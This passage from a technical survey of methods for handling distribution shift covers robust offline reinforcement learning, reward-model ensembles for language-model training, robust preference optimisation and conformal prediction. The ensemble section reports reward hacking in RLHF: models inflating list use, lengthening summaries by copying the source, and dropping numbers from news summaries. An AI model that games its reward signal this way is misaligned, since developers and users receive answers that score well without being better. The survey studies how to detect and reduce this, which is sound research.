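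where V(π, Q) is the expected total reward of π under the transitions Q. Suppose the confidence region for action A's success probability runs from 0.79 to 0.81, and ρ is 0.10. The inner minimum then ranges from 0.69 to 0.71 and the outer minimum is 0.69, the same score as in the two-action example. More data narrow the region towards 0.80, and the score approaches 0.70.

For total variation sets, Blanchet and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the shortfall of the chosen policy is at most

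√C · H² · √( c₁ · log(c₂HM/δ) / n ),

where M measures the size of the class of candidate models, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and C is a coverage coefficient. Apart from logarithmic factors, the shortfall thus falls as n^(−1/2). The version for KL sets has the same rate but a further factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

The coefficient C compares the log with the states and actions that the best robust policy would visit. For a given environment and step, one divides the frequency of each state-action pair under that policy by its frequency in the log, squares the ratio and averages it over the log. C is the largest such average over all steps and all environments in the robust set around the true nominal model, and the theorem requires it to be finite. This condition is weaker than requiring the log to cover every action in every state, because the log only has to cover the pairs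 that the best robust policy would visit in those environments.

The condition is still demanding because the log comes from the unchanged environment but must cover the states the policy would reach if the environment changed. A total variation ball allows some probability to go to any state, so unless the analyst restricts the ball, the log must contain the robust policy's action in every state from the second step on.

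### The robust optimum as yardstick

The shortfall in this theorem is the highest worst-case value of any policy minus the worst-case value of the policy that the method chose. Both worst cases are taken over the robust set that the user supplied. Blanchet and colleagues list that set among the learner's inputs, along with the class of candidate models. Shi and Chi measure their shortfall in the same way.

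The two-action example shows that a policy with a small shortfall can still be the worse choice in deployment. With unlimited data and ρ = 0.02, the method picks A, which has the best worst case for that radius (0.78 against 0.75), so the shortfall is zero. With ρ = 0.10 it picks B, again with zero shortfall. If A's success probability in deployment is 0.70, the user who set ρ = 0.02 gets 0.05 less per decision than B would have given. If it is still 0.80, the user who set ρ = 0.10 gets 0.05 less than A would have given. The n^(−1/2) rate describes how quickly each user approaches the best policy for the chosen radius, and it holds whether or not that radius was chosen well.

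The method provides a useful guarantee if the deployment transitions lie in the robust set around the true nominal model. In that case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's score is a lower bound on its value in deployment. This probability covers only errors in estimating the nominal model, not whether the deployment transitions lie in the set.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of "dual pessimism" for offline problems with safety limits. The method lowers the estimated reward and raises the estimated safety cost of actions that are unsafe or missing from the log. Because the formal problem has a single, fixed transition function, both adjustments address policy-induced shift (and known hazards), and neither accounts for a changed environment, though the similar name could suggest otherwise.

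### Training at one radius and testing at another

The user has to supply the radius, so it matters how much harm a wrong one does. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, report a small experiment on this question. In their online method, RoMEX, several agents learn by acting in the training environment rather than from a fixed log. The experiment therefore gives evidence about the radius of the robust set, but it does not test count penalties or the coverage of a log.

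In Ghosh and colleagues' game, each of four agents chooses a safe or a risky action. If all four take the risk, they fall into a trap with probability 0.6 in the training environment, and the probability is proportionally lower when fewer do. If they avoid the trap, their reward is higher on average when more of them take the risk. If all four choose the safe action, they never fall into the trap. The test environments add a shift of up to 0.5 to the 0.6, which doesn't affect four safe agents. The researchers trained the agents at one radius, froze their policies and tested them under different shifts.

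In the main comparison, Ghosh and colleagues trained one set of agents with a radius of 0.3 and another with no robustness. Without a shift, the robust agents earned less, 0.338 against 0.392. The two sets earned about the same at a shift of 0.1, and at 0.4 the robust agents earned 0.277 against 0.063. A second experiment varied the training radius, with three random seeds and 50 test episodes for each. The figures after ± are the spreads they report.

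| Training radius | Return without a shift | Return at a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 ± 0.444 | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

A radius of 0.1, a quarter of the actual shift, gave almost 80% of the improvement from the best radius. Radii from 0.2 upwards gave nearly the same returns, and Ghosh and colleagues warn against ranking them, given the spread. Too large a radius lowered returns only slightly, by about 0.03 when there was no shift. These figures suggest that a rough guess at the radius is much better than not using one.

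This may be due in large part to the game's design. At a shift of 0.4, four risky agents fall into the trap every time, so any radius that moves the agents away from joint risk-taking helps a great deal, and a larger one adds little. The two-action example has a similar plateau, since every radius above 0.05 leads to B, but a radius of 0.04 leads to A and gives no protection. How much a radius that is too small helps depends on where the decision changes, which differs from problem to problem.

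The evidence is also limited. With a radius of zero and no shift, the spread is larger than the average return, so the loss in return from caution is very uncertain in this game. The shift acts in exactly the direction that the robust set is designed to cover, and the game includes an option that the shift does not affect. Real changes in an environment may not meet either condition. The agents also learned independently, without the joint equilibrium calculation that the method's theory assumes, and Ghosh and colleagues themselves call the evaluation preliminary.

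They also trained an older, table-based robust method with the same radius of 0.3. Its return fell from about 0.367 to 0.156 over the range of shifts, a much steeper decline than RoMEX's. Two methods with the same stated radius can give quite different protection because they estimate the worst case differently. It is therefore worth testing a trained policy under several simulated shifts, including some larger than the radius, before relying on the radius to describe what the policy can withstand.

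## Reward-model ensembles in language-model training

A language model rarely writes the same answer twice, so visit counts are a poor measure of uncertainty. Its developers can instead train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it.

### From preferences to a policy

A reward model is a network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and fit the network so that

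Pr(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A difference of 1 in the scores thus predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer.

Developers then optimize the policy, here the language model, against these scores. The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead changes the model itself to maximize the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model.

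Both methods favour answers that the reward model scores too highly, which is the optimizer's curse again. Suppose raters slightly preferred the longer of two summaries. Training may then produce summaries much longer than any the raters compared, so the scores for those summaries are extrapolations. This is policy-induced shift, since the raters' tastes have not changed. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but quality does not. The KL term slows the shift but doesn't correct the scores.

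The cautious score of an ensemble of k reward models is usually either the minimum of the k scores or their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Suppose five members score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 3.5. The second has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2.0. After subtracting one standard deviation, the first scores 1.93 and the second 0.88, so the order reverses. The first answer also has the higher minimum.

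### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much such ensembles help in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size. Each ensemble had five members that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

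The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with their source. For the first two, the reward models learned from human preference pairs. Such pairs determine only the differences between scores, so each ensemble member could add its own constant for every prompt, making minima and spreads across the ensemble meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

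The reward models were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the same source as their training data. At the largest size, they predicted the raters' choice between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored 16 candidate answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time. Accuracy on the source distribution therefore gave little indication of how the models would behave under optimization.

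Ensembles improved the results. In best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries at the largest model size, the selected summary beat the starting model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with the mean of a pretraining ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining the scores. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. Subtracting the spread helped slightly with smaller models on the Reddit task, but most of the gain came from averaging.

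The win rates come from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better when a separate language model, PaLM 2, was the evaluator, but its evaluations showed more reward hacking during RLHF.

Some failures appeared in every member and in the ensemble as well:

- About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After RLHF with the ensemble, the share was about 50%.
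- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters that they shared with the post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty reasonably well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reviews earlier work and similarly concludes that, without more information about unfamiliar answers, ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

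Averaging works much better when the errors are independent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used a small simulated world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The data contained little about the outer room, and single reward networks sometimes gave places in it a very high score by accident. New agents trained on a single network often earned almost nothing. Every new agent trained on the mean of five networks did at least as well as the agent that had collected the data. The accidental high scores were in different places in different networks, so averaging reduced them.

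### Does disagreement track error?

An ensemble's spread works as a penalty only if it is larger where the ensemble's average is more wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured whether this holds for reward models of summaries. They fine-tuned all members from one pretrained model, giving each a new random final layer and a different random half of the preference pairs.

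The true probability that people prefer one summary to another is unknown, so Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on the full data set and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew labels from that model, trained ensembles on some of those labels, and compared each ensemble's spread with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members, where spread accounted for about 13% of the variation in error.

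Gleave and Irving also used disagreement among ensemble members to choose which pairs people should label. After 4,096 comparisons, this had not significantly improved accuracy over choosing pairs at random. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found an advantage for ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, which supports this explanation.

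### The shared-error formula

Suppose each of k members has error variance s² and the errors of any two members have correlation c, with c at least zero. One can then write each error as a part common to all members, with variance c·s², plus an independent part of its own, with variance (1 − c)·s². Averaging divides only the second part by k:

error variance of the average = c·s² + (1 − c)·s²/k.

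The common part moves all k scores up or down together, so it cancels when one compares members with each other. The expected variance among the scores is therefore

visible spread² = (1 − c)·s².

With s = 1, c = 0.8 and k = 5, the average has an error variance of 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.84 and a typical error of 0.92. The visible spread is √0.2, or 0.45. An analyst who assumed the members were independent would divide this spread by √5 and expect an error of 0.20.

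| Correlation c | Typical error of the average | Visible spread | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 4.38 |

As the correlation c rises, the error grows and the spread shrinks. The last column gives the multiple of the spread that equals one typical error. This multiple depends on c, so the developer needs to know c to set the penalty.

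Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot provide this information. For example, suppose every member gives answers with lists one extra point. Lists may really make answers one point better, or all members may share an error of one point. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is every statistic computed from them. (Afrin and Shihab divide by k rather than k − 1 when they compute disagreement, so their definition gives a spread of 0.40 in the example above.)

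A search exploits the error that remains after averaging. If that error has variance v, mean zero over the candidates, and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then the best of K candidates is overrated by at most √(2v · ln K) on average. For K = 64, the limit is 2.6 when v = 0.84, and 1.3 when the five members are independent and v = 0.2. If the errors are jointly normal, the spread is independent of the average error. A developer who selects by the mean would therefore see a typical spread of 0.45 on the winning answer, however many candidates the search covered.

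The bound assumes that the errors stay centred on zero as the search proceeds. RLHF can break this assumption by moving the policy towards answers that all ensemble members overrate. Afrin and Shihab say that their result does not cover such training in general.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four judges reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. That corresponds to an error correlation c of about 0.56 if the judges are equally accurate. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own noise looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

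Another test used 120 school-level maths problems with checkable answers, 32 candidate answers per problem and five judges. Selecting by the plain mean of the judges' scores found a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the minimum, a penalty for disagreement or weights based on the error covariance each gave about 10.8%, a difference well within sampling error. Panels of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average. The generator was weak, solving only 3% of problems, so the test had little power to separate the rules. Still, the results agree with the T5 findings that averaging helps somewhat and the penalty adds little measurable benefit.

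### More diverse members and fresh labels

Developers can try to improve an ensemble by adding members of the same kind, but this reduces only the term (1 − c)·s²/k. In the example, even an unlimited number of them would lower the typical error only from 0.92 to 0.89.

More diverse members lower c and so reduce the shared part of the error. Cutting c from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the typical error to 0.77, and the larger spread between members gives a better warning. Using different pretraining seeds evidently has some of this effect. But the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles all learned from the same preference pairs, so they shared any mistake in those pairs. This includes ordinary estimation error. If the sample happens to contain too many raters who like lists, for example, every member is affected.

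Fresh labels can correct shared errors because they bring in information from outside the ensemble. People comparing the new policy's answers can reject the unnecessary lists, and all members can learn from those labels. This reduces both parts of the error, but only for the kinds of answers people have checked, and further training may produce new kinds. Developers should also label some high-scoring answers on which all members agree, because choosing answers by disagreement alone targets the errors that averaging already reduces.

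New labels from the same raters may repeat those raters' mistakes. Gleave and Irving recall an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of articles. The project's researchers thought raters under time pressure had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. More comparisons under the same pressure would probably have reinforced the copying.

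Neither remedy addresses users whose tastes differ from the raters'. An ensemble may predict the raters' preferences perfectly, with no spread among its members, and still be wrong about the users. This is deployment shift, and correcting it requires labels from the users or an explicit allowance for the difference.

### Distributionally robust preference optimization

Since 2025, several papers have added such an allowance to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

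−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π_ref the starting model and β a scale. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The robust versions minimise the worst-case average loss over an ambiguity set.

The radius means different things in different papers. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025), it represents the gap between the preferences in the training data and those of users in other regions, demographic groups or periods. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball to protect against changes in the prompts. *TPO* (2026) treats preference labels, prompts and group weights as separate sources of shift, and allows each group its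 own radius.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the type of ball also matters. A KL ball only re-weights the existing comparisons, as with the bakery's log. If short answers are preferred in 30% of those comparisons but would be preferred in 50% of users' comparisons, a radius of about 0.087 covers the change. A Wasserstein ball can also alter the comparisons themselves, but comparisons that are close by its distance measure may not seem similar to people.

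Xu and colleagues developed one method using a KL ball and another using a Wasserstein ball, and in both the user sets the amount of robustness. Their practical KL method replaces the radius with a temperature τ, which controls how strongly training emphasises comparisons with high losses. They report results for τ between 0.005 and 0.1. The Wasserstein method penalises the loss's sensitivity to changes in the data, with a coefficient of 0.005 or 0.01. Neither algorithm measures how far one group's preferences are from another's.

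The Wasserstein penalty also relies on an approximation from a theorem that assumes the radius shrinks as 1/√n, in line with estimation error. The penalty is meant to address deployment shift, but the theorem does not justify the approximation when the difference between raters and users stays fixed as n grows.

In one test, Xu and colleagues trained small models on simulated preferences that mainly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated them as the preferences shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training preferences but much worse after a large shift, while both robust methods stayed stable. This is good evidence that some robustness can help with a simulated shift, but it does not establish how much robustness a developer should use for real users.

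Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, explicitly separate the part that data can repair. They argue that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers, but that noise in the preferences persists because people are inconsistent and automatic judges make mistakes. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore protects only the preference probability. If a share q of votes favours the first answer, the worst case may use any probability p with

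(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q).

With ρ = 0.1 and an even split, p can range from 0.34 to 0.66, whether the pair has ten votes or ten thousand. But a pair with a single vote has q = 0 or 1, so the range vanishes and the method treats that vote as certain unless the user first smooths the labels.

Kim and colleagues compared three values of ρ on a public set of preference data. They simulated noise by replacing each preference probability q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q), where α is the chance that a label is flipped. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred answer. DrDPO is an earlier robust method.

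| Method | No flips | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The smallest radius worked best without noise, and the largest worked best under heavy noise. At α = 0.3, both older methods beat all three versions of DPO-PRO, although Kim and colleagues say their method does better at every noise level on this kind of measure.

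Even the largest radius was too small to cover the noise on clear preferences. If the true probability is 0.9, flipping labels at α = 0.3 lowers it to 0.66, and the ball around 0.66 would need a ρ of about 0.26 to include 0.9. At α = 0.6, the required ρ is about 0.95. The true preference for such pairs lies outside the ambiguity set, so the gains at α = 0.6 must come from a general reduction in the model's confidence.

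In a second task, Kim and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.1 and trained a model to write priority rules for a maternal health phone service. Without added noise, DPO-PRO's rules won 35.3% of comparisons with the rules in the training data, and ordinary DPO's won 55.0%. With noise at α = 0.3, DPO-PRO's won 63.9% and ordinary DPO's won 45.0%. The better method depended on α, which the researchers set and neither method received as an input.

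## Prediction intervals and shift estimated from a single data set

Most of the methods so far leave the user to choose the size of the shift. A few try to estimate it from the data, even when all the data come from one source. One of these uses prediction intervals, which give a range for a single future outcome rather than a bound on an average loss.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction can build such intervals from any forecasting model. Suppose the bakery has a model μ(x) that forecasts demand from the weather and the day of the week. The owner takes n days that were not used to train the model and computes a score for each, here the absolute error |y − μ(x)|. For 95% coverage, the owner sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 days, this is the 95th score. If that score is 20 loaves, the interval for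 a new day is the forecast plus or minus 20 loaves.

The guarantee comes from the rank of the new day's score. If the new day and the 99 logged days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 days is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95. A poor model makes the intervals wider, but they keep the same guarantee.

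As the log grows, the allowance for estimation error disappears. The threshold covers 96.0% of the logged scores with 99 days of data and 95.01% with 9,999 days. The interval still keeps some width, because demand varies from day to day however well the bakery knows its distribution.

Without exchangeability the rank argument fails, even if only the inputs change. Suppose the 20-loaf margin covers 98% of dry days and 83% of rainy days. In the first town one day in five is rainy, which gives 95% coverage overall. In the second town three days in five are rainy, and coverage falls to 89%, although customers in both towns respond to rain in the same way.

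In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested how distribution shift affects the coverage of prediction intervals on nine public regression data sets. They split each data set at random into equal parts for training, calibration and testing, fitted a random forest and built 95% intervals, repeating this 50 times. In each repetition, they re-weighted the test records in proportion to exp(a · vᵀ(x − x̄)), where v is the direction in which the inputs vary most, x̄ is their average and a sets the strength of the shift, from −0.64 to 0.64. Coverage frequently fell below 95%, sometimes far below, and a small shift was often enough to cause this. The usual random split hides this problem because it makes the test records exchangeable with the rest, as random folds do in cross-validation.

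### Re-collected image test sets

The researchers designed those shifts themselves. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues instead tried to avoid any shift. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition benchmarks, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr images uploaded in a similar period to the originals and had crowd workers check the labels with nearly the same instructions.

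Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the models, with 95% confidence intervals for sampling error in brackets.

| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 98.4% (98.1–98.6) | 95.5% (94.5–96.4) |
| Cuda-convnet, CIFAR-10 | 88.5% (87.9–89.2) | 77.5% (75.7–79.3) |
| Best ImageNet model | 82.9% (82.5–83.2) | 72.2% (71.3–73.1) |
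| AlexNet, ImageNet | 56.5% (56.1–57.0) | 44.0% (43.0–45.0) |

The original ImageNet test set measures the best model's accuracy to within about 0.4 points, but the model's accuracy on the new images was 10.7 points lower, at about 72%. A larger original test set would have reduced the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 72%.

Alternatively, researchers may have tuned their models to the old test images over the years. Recht and colleagues argue against this because the ranking of models hardly changed. Each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 about 1.7. If tuning were responsible, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. They acknowledge that tuning could still account for a similar drop in accuracy across all models, but they consider a difference between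 the distributions the most likely cause.

Accuracy was also sensitive to the choice of images. Several crowd workers saw each candidate image, and the share who accepted its label is the image's selection frequency. The main new ImageNet set matched the original's measured selection frequencies. Two further sets drew on the same Flickr candidates but favoured images with higher frequencies. All three sets contain correctly labelled images, but compared with the original set, average accuracy changed by −11.8 points on the matched set, −3.2 on images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and +2.1 on the images with the highest frequencies.

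Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced much of the drop to the matching step. With only about ten workers per image, a measured frequency is noisy. The Flickr candidates were on average less clear than the original ImageNet images, so a score of 80% was more likely to be an overestimate for a candidate than for an original image. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched Flickr images. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remained unexplained. Anzaku (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, mentions another possible cause, which is that the two sets may differ in how many images have several valid labels.

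The correction changes only the explanation for the shift. The new images really were harder, and a model used on them would lose almost 12 points. For an ideal replication, 3.6 points is the better estimate of the loss in accuracy. The images were harder because of sampling error from the limited number of workers per image, not the number of images. In a simple illustrative model from Engstrom and colleagues, ten workers per image produce a set in which 29% of the images follow the unfiltered Flickr distribution, however many images the set contains. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%.

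### A worst-case quantile

Cauchois and colleagues keep the forecasting model and raise the threshold on the score. They choose the lowest threshold that gives the required coverage under every score distribution in a divergence ball around the source P₀. The divergence of a distribution P from P₀ is the average, under P₀, of f(p/p₀), where p/p₀ is the ratio of their probabilities. Setting f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives the chi-squared divergence.

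To reduce coverage as cheaply as possible, a shift only needs to move probability from covered to uncovered outcomes. The calculation therefore involves just two outcomes. If coverage moves from β to z, the divergence is at least

(z − β)² / (2β(1 − β)).

Setting this equal to the radius ρ and solving for z gives the lowest possible coverage, β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)). For β = 0.95 and ρ = 0.02, this is 0.95 − √(0.04 × 0.0475), or about 90.6%.

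One can also calculate the source coverage needed to keep worst-case coverage at 95%. The last column of the table shows how much wider this makes the interval if forecast errors are normally distributed.

| Radius ρ | Lowest coverage of a 95% set | Source coverage needed | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 91.9% | 97.3% | 1.13 |
| 0.02 | 90.6% | 97.9% | 1.18 |
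| 0.10 | 85.3% | 99.1% | 1.34 |

None of these figures depends on the sample size. If the true divergence is at most ρ, estimation error lowers the robust set's guaranteed coverage below the target by a term of order 1/n, which a small correction can remove.

A radius chosen for one scaling of f gives the wrong amount of protection under another. Cauchois and colleagues print the formula for the lowest coverage next to f(t) = (t − 1)², but it is correct for f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, which they give elsewhere as the chi-squared divergence. Without the factor of one half, coverage at radii of 0.02 and 0.10 could fall only to 91.9% and 88.1%.

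*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for total variation, with both gaps in one line. If the deployment distribution is within ρ of the source, then with 95% confidence over the c calibration records, coverage is at least

1 − α − ρ − √(ln 40 / 2c),

where 1 − α is the nominal coverage. For α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 85.7% with 1,000 records and 89.6% with 100,000. It never exceeds 90%.

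On the nine regression data sets, Cauchois and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.01, roughly the median divergence of the shifts they had created. Average coverage stayed above 95% on five data sets where the ordinary intervals had failed. They report divergences of 0.02 to 0.05 for four of these and 3.65 for the fifth, all larger than ρ. The method can succeed when the divergence exceeds ρ because a large change in the inputs may barely affect the forecast errors. But they used knowledge of the shifts to choose 0.01, so the experiment tested the worst-case quantile and not any way to estimate ρ.

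*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise separates a radius for sampling error from two budgets for shift. In tests on artificially corrupted images, the highlighted budgets are just large enough for measured coverage to reach the target. A user can check whether the budgets are large enough only with labelled images from the shifted environment.

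### A radius from shifts inside the data

Cauchois and colleagues estimate a radius from the source data alone by looking for groups of records that the model predicts badly. They reason that future data might shift at least as much as some parts of the present data differ from the whole. If the future population is a new mixture of the same groups, a set that covers each group well will also cover the mixture.

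The first version of the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the smallest group to protect, say a third of the records, and draw many random directions in the space of inputs.
2. For each direction, sort the records along it and consider every unbroken run that is large enough. If the direction is temperature, one such group might be all days between 10 and 18 degrees. Find the group with the lowest coverage.
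3. Raise the score threshold until, for most directions (for instance 95% of them), even the worst group has the target coverage.
4. Find the largest ρ whose worst-case quantile is no higher than this threshold.

Suppose the bakery protects groups of at least a fifth of its days, and the rainy days turn out to be the worst group. A margin of 30 loaves covers 95% of rainy days and 99.5% of dry ones, or 98.6% of all days. By the formula above, the radius is

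(0.986 − 0.95)² / (2 × 0.986 × 0.014) ≈ 0.047.

The last step leaves the interval unchanged and identifies which other shifts the same 30-loaf margin would withstand, including some that change how demand depends on the weather.

This radius does not go to zero as the log grows, so it reflects more than estimation error. Some of it is estimation error, because the worst of many groups looks bad partly by chance. In one simulation, Cauchois and colleagues gave the method a perfectly specified model, for which no group was truly harder to predict, and the robust intervals were still slightly wider than the ordinary ones. More data reduce the part of the radius that comes from chance.

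The remainder measures variation within the first town, however different the second town is. It also depends on the smallest group size, which the user chooses. If the bakery protected only the whole log, the radius would be zero. Allowing smaller groups usually brings in worse ones, which makes the radius larger. The user therefore still has to judge the size of the shift, although "a group as unusual as the worst fifth of our days" is easier to discuss than a chi-squared radius.

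A second version replaces the random directions with a single estimated one. It uses half of the calibration data to regress the scores on the inputs and find the direction in which errors grow, then sets the threshold with the other half. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this version is consistent, meaning that as the sample grows, coverage reaches the target for every sufficiently large group on one side of a plane through the input space. The proof requires one direction to be the worst at every threshold, which they call a strong assumption. The assumption holds, for example, if the inputs are normally distributed and the noise in the outcome increases along one direction.

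Consistency here means finding the worst group in the source distribution, not that the estimated radius approaches the distance to the deployment distribution. Cauchois and colleagues call their way of estimating plausible shifts "well-motivated, but still heuristic".

They then tested the procedure on re-collected images. They trained a network on 70% of each original data set, calibrated on the other 30% and repeated this over 20 random splits. Ordinary conformal sets with a nominal coverage of 95% covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images. On the new ImageNet images, sets with a nominal coverage of 90% covered 80%. Both versions of the procedure, and a variant that finds the direction by classification, gave higher coverage without substantially larger sets.

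In hindsight, the two-outcome formula gives the minimum size of the shift behind each failure. A fall in coverage from 95% to 88% requires a divergence of at least 0.052, and a fall from 90% to 80% requires at least 0.056. The fixed radius of 0.01 would have been too small to contain either shift.

The improvement is encouraging because the shift was real and nobody designed the procedure around it. Cauchois and colleagues find it notable that all three ways of choosing directions did about equally well, since their assumptions about the shift are unlikely to match how the new images came about. The estimates may be robust, or any moderate increase in the threshold might have helped as much. A comparison with a fixed 98% level would have helped to decide between these explanations, but they compared their sets only with ordinary conformal sets at the nominal level. For ImageNet, they used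 images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, on which average accuracy had fallen by only 3.2 points, rather than the matched set, which would have been a harder test.

Inputs from the deployment environment would make the estimate less speculative, even without outcomes. Tibshirani and colleagues re-weight the calibration records to match the new inputs. This is valid if only the distribution of inputs has changed and the ratio of their new to old probabilities is known, but Cauchois and colleagues consider that ratio very hard to obtain for inputs with many dimensions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, instead calibrate on a classifier's predicted labels for new images. Their lower bound on coverage depends on the classifier's loss on the source distribution and on the size of the shift,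 measured by Wasserstein distance, which they assume is bounded. In their tests, the method recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

### Calibrated inference

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, look for evidence of shift in the disagreement between several analyses of the same data. They want a confidence interval for a fixed quantity in a target population, such as the average number of extra loaves sold because of a discount. The data come from a slightly distorted version of that population, for instance because of how they were collected.

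Their model treats the distortion as random. It divides the possible outcomes into many small cells of equal probability and multiplies the probability of each by an independent random weight. No cell is more exposed than another, and the distortion is not hostile, unlike the worst case in a ball. Under this model, the variance of any sample average around its target value is

δ² · σ² / n,

where σ² is the variance of a single record. The factor δ is 1 if there is no distortion. It has the same value for every quantity that one might average, so an analyst who learns it from one set of comparisons can use it elsewhere.

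One simulation makes δ easy to interpret. It draws m records from the target population, then draws n records from those m with replacement. The variance of the average is then about σ²(1/n + 1/m), so δ² is about 1 + n/m. With m = 500 and a log of 1,000 records, δ is about 1.73. With 100,000 records it is about 14, so a standard confidence interval would be about 14 times too narrow. The standard formula misses this because it relies on the spread of individual records, which is nearly the same as in the target population.

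Different estimators of the same quantity do react differently to the distortion. Suppose the analyst has K estimates from regressions that adjust for different sets of variables. If they are uncorrelated, the 95% interval is

θ̂ ± t · σ_bet / √(K − 1),

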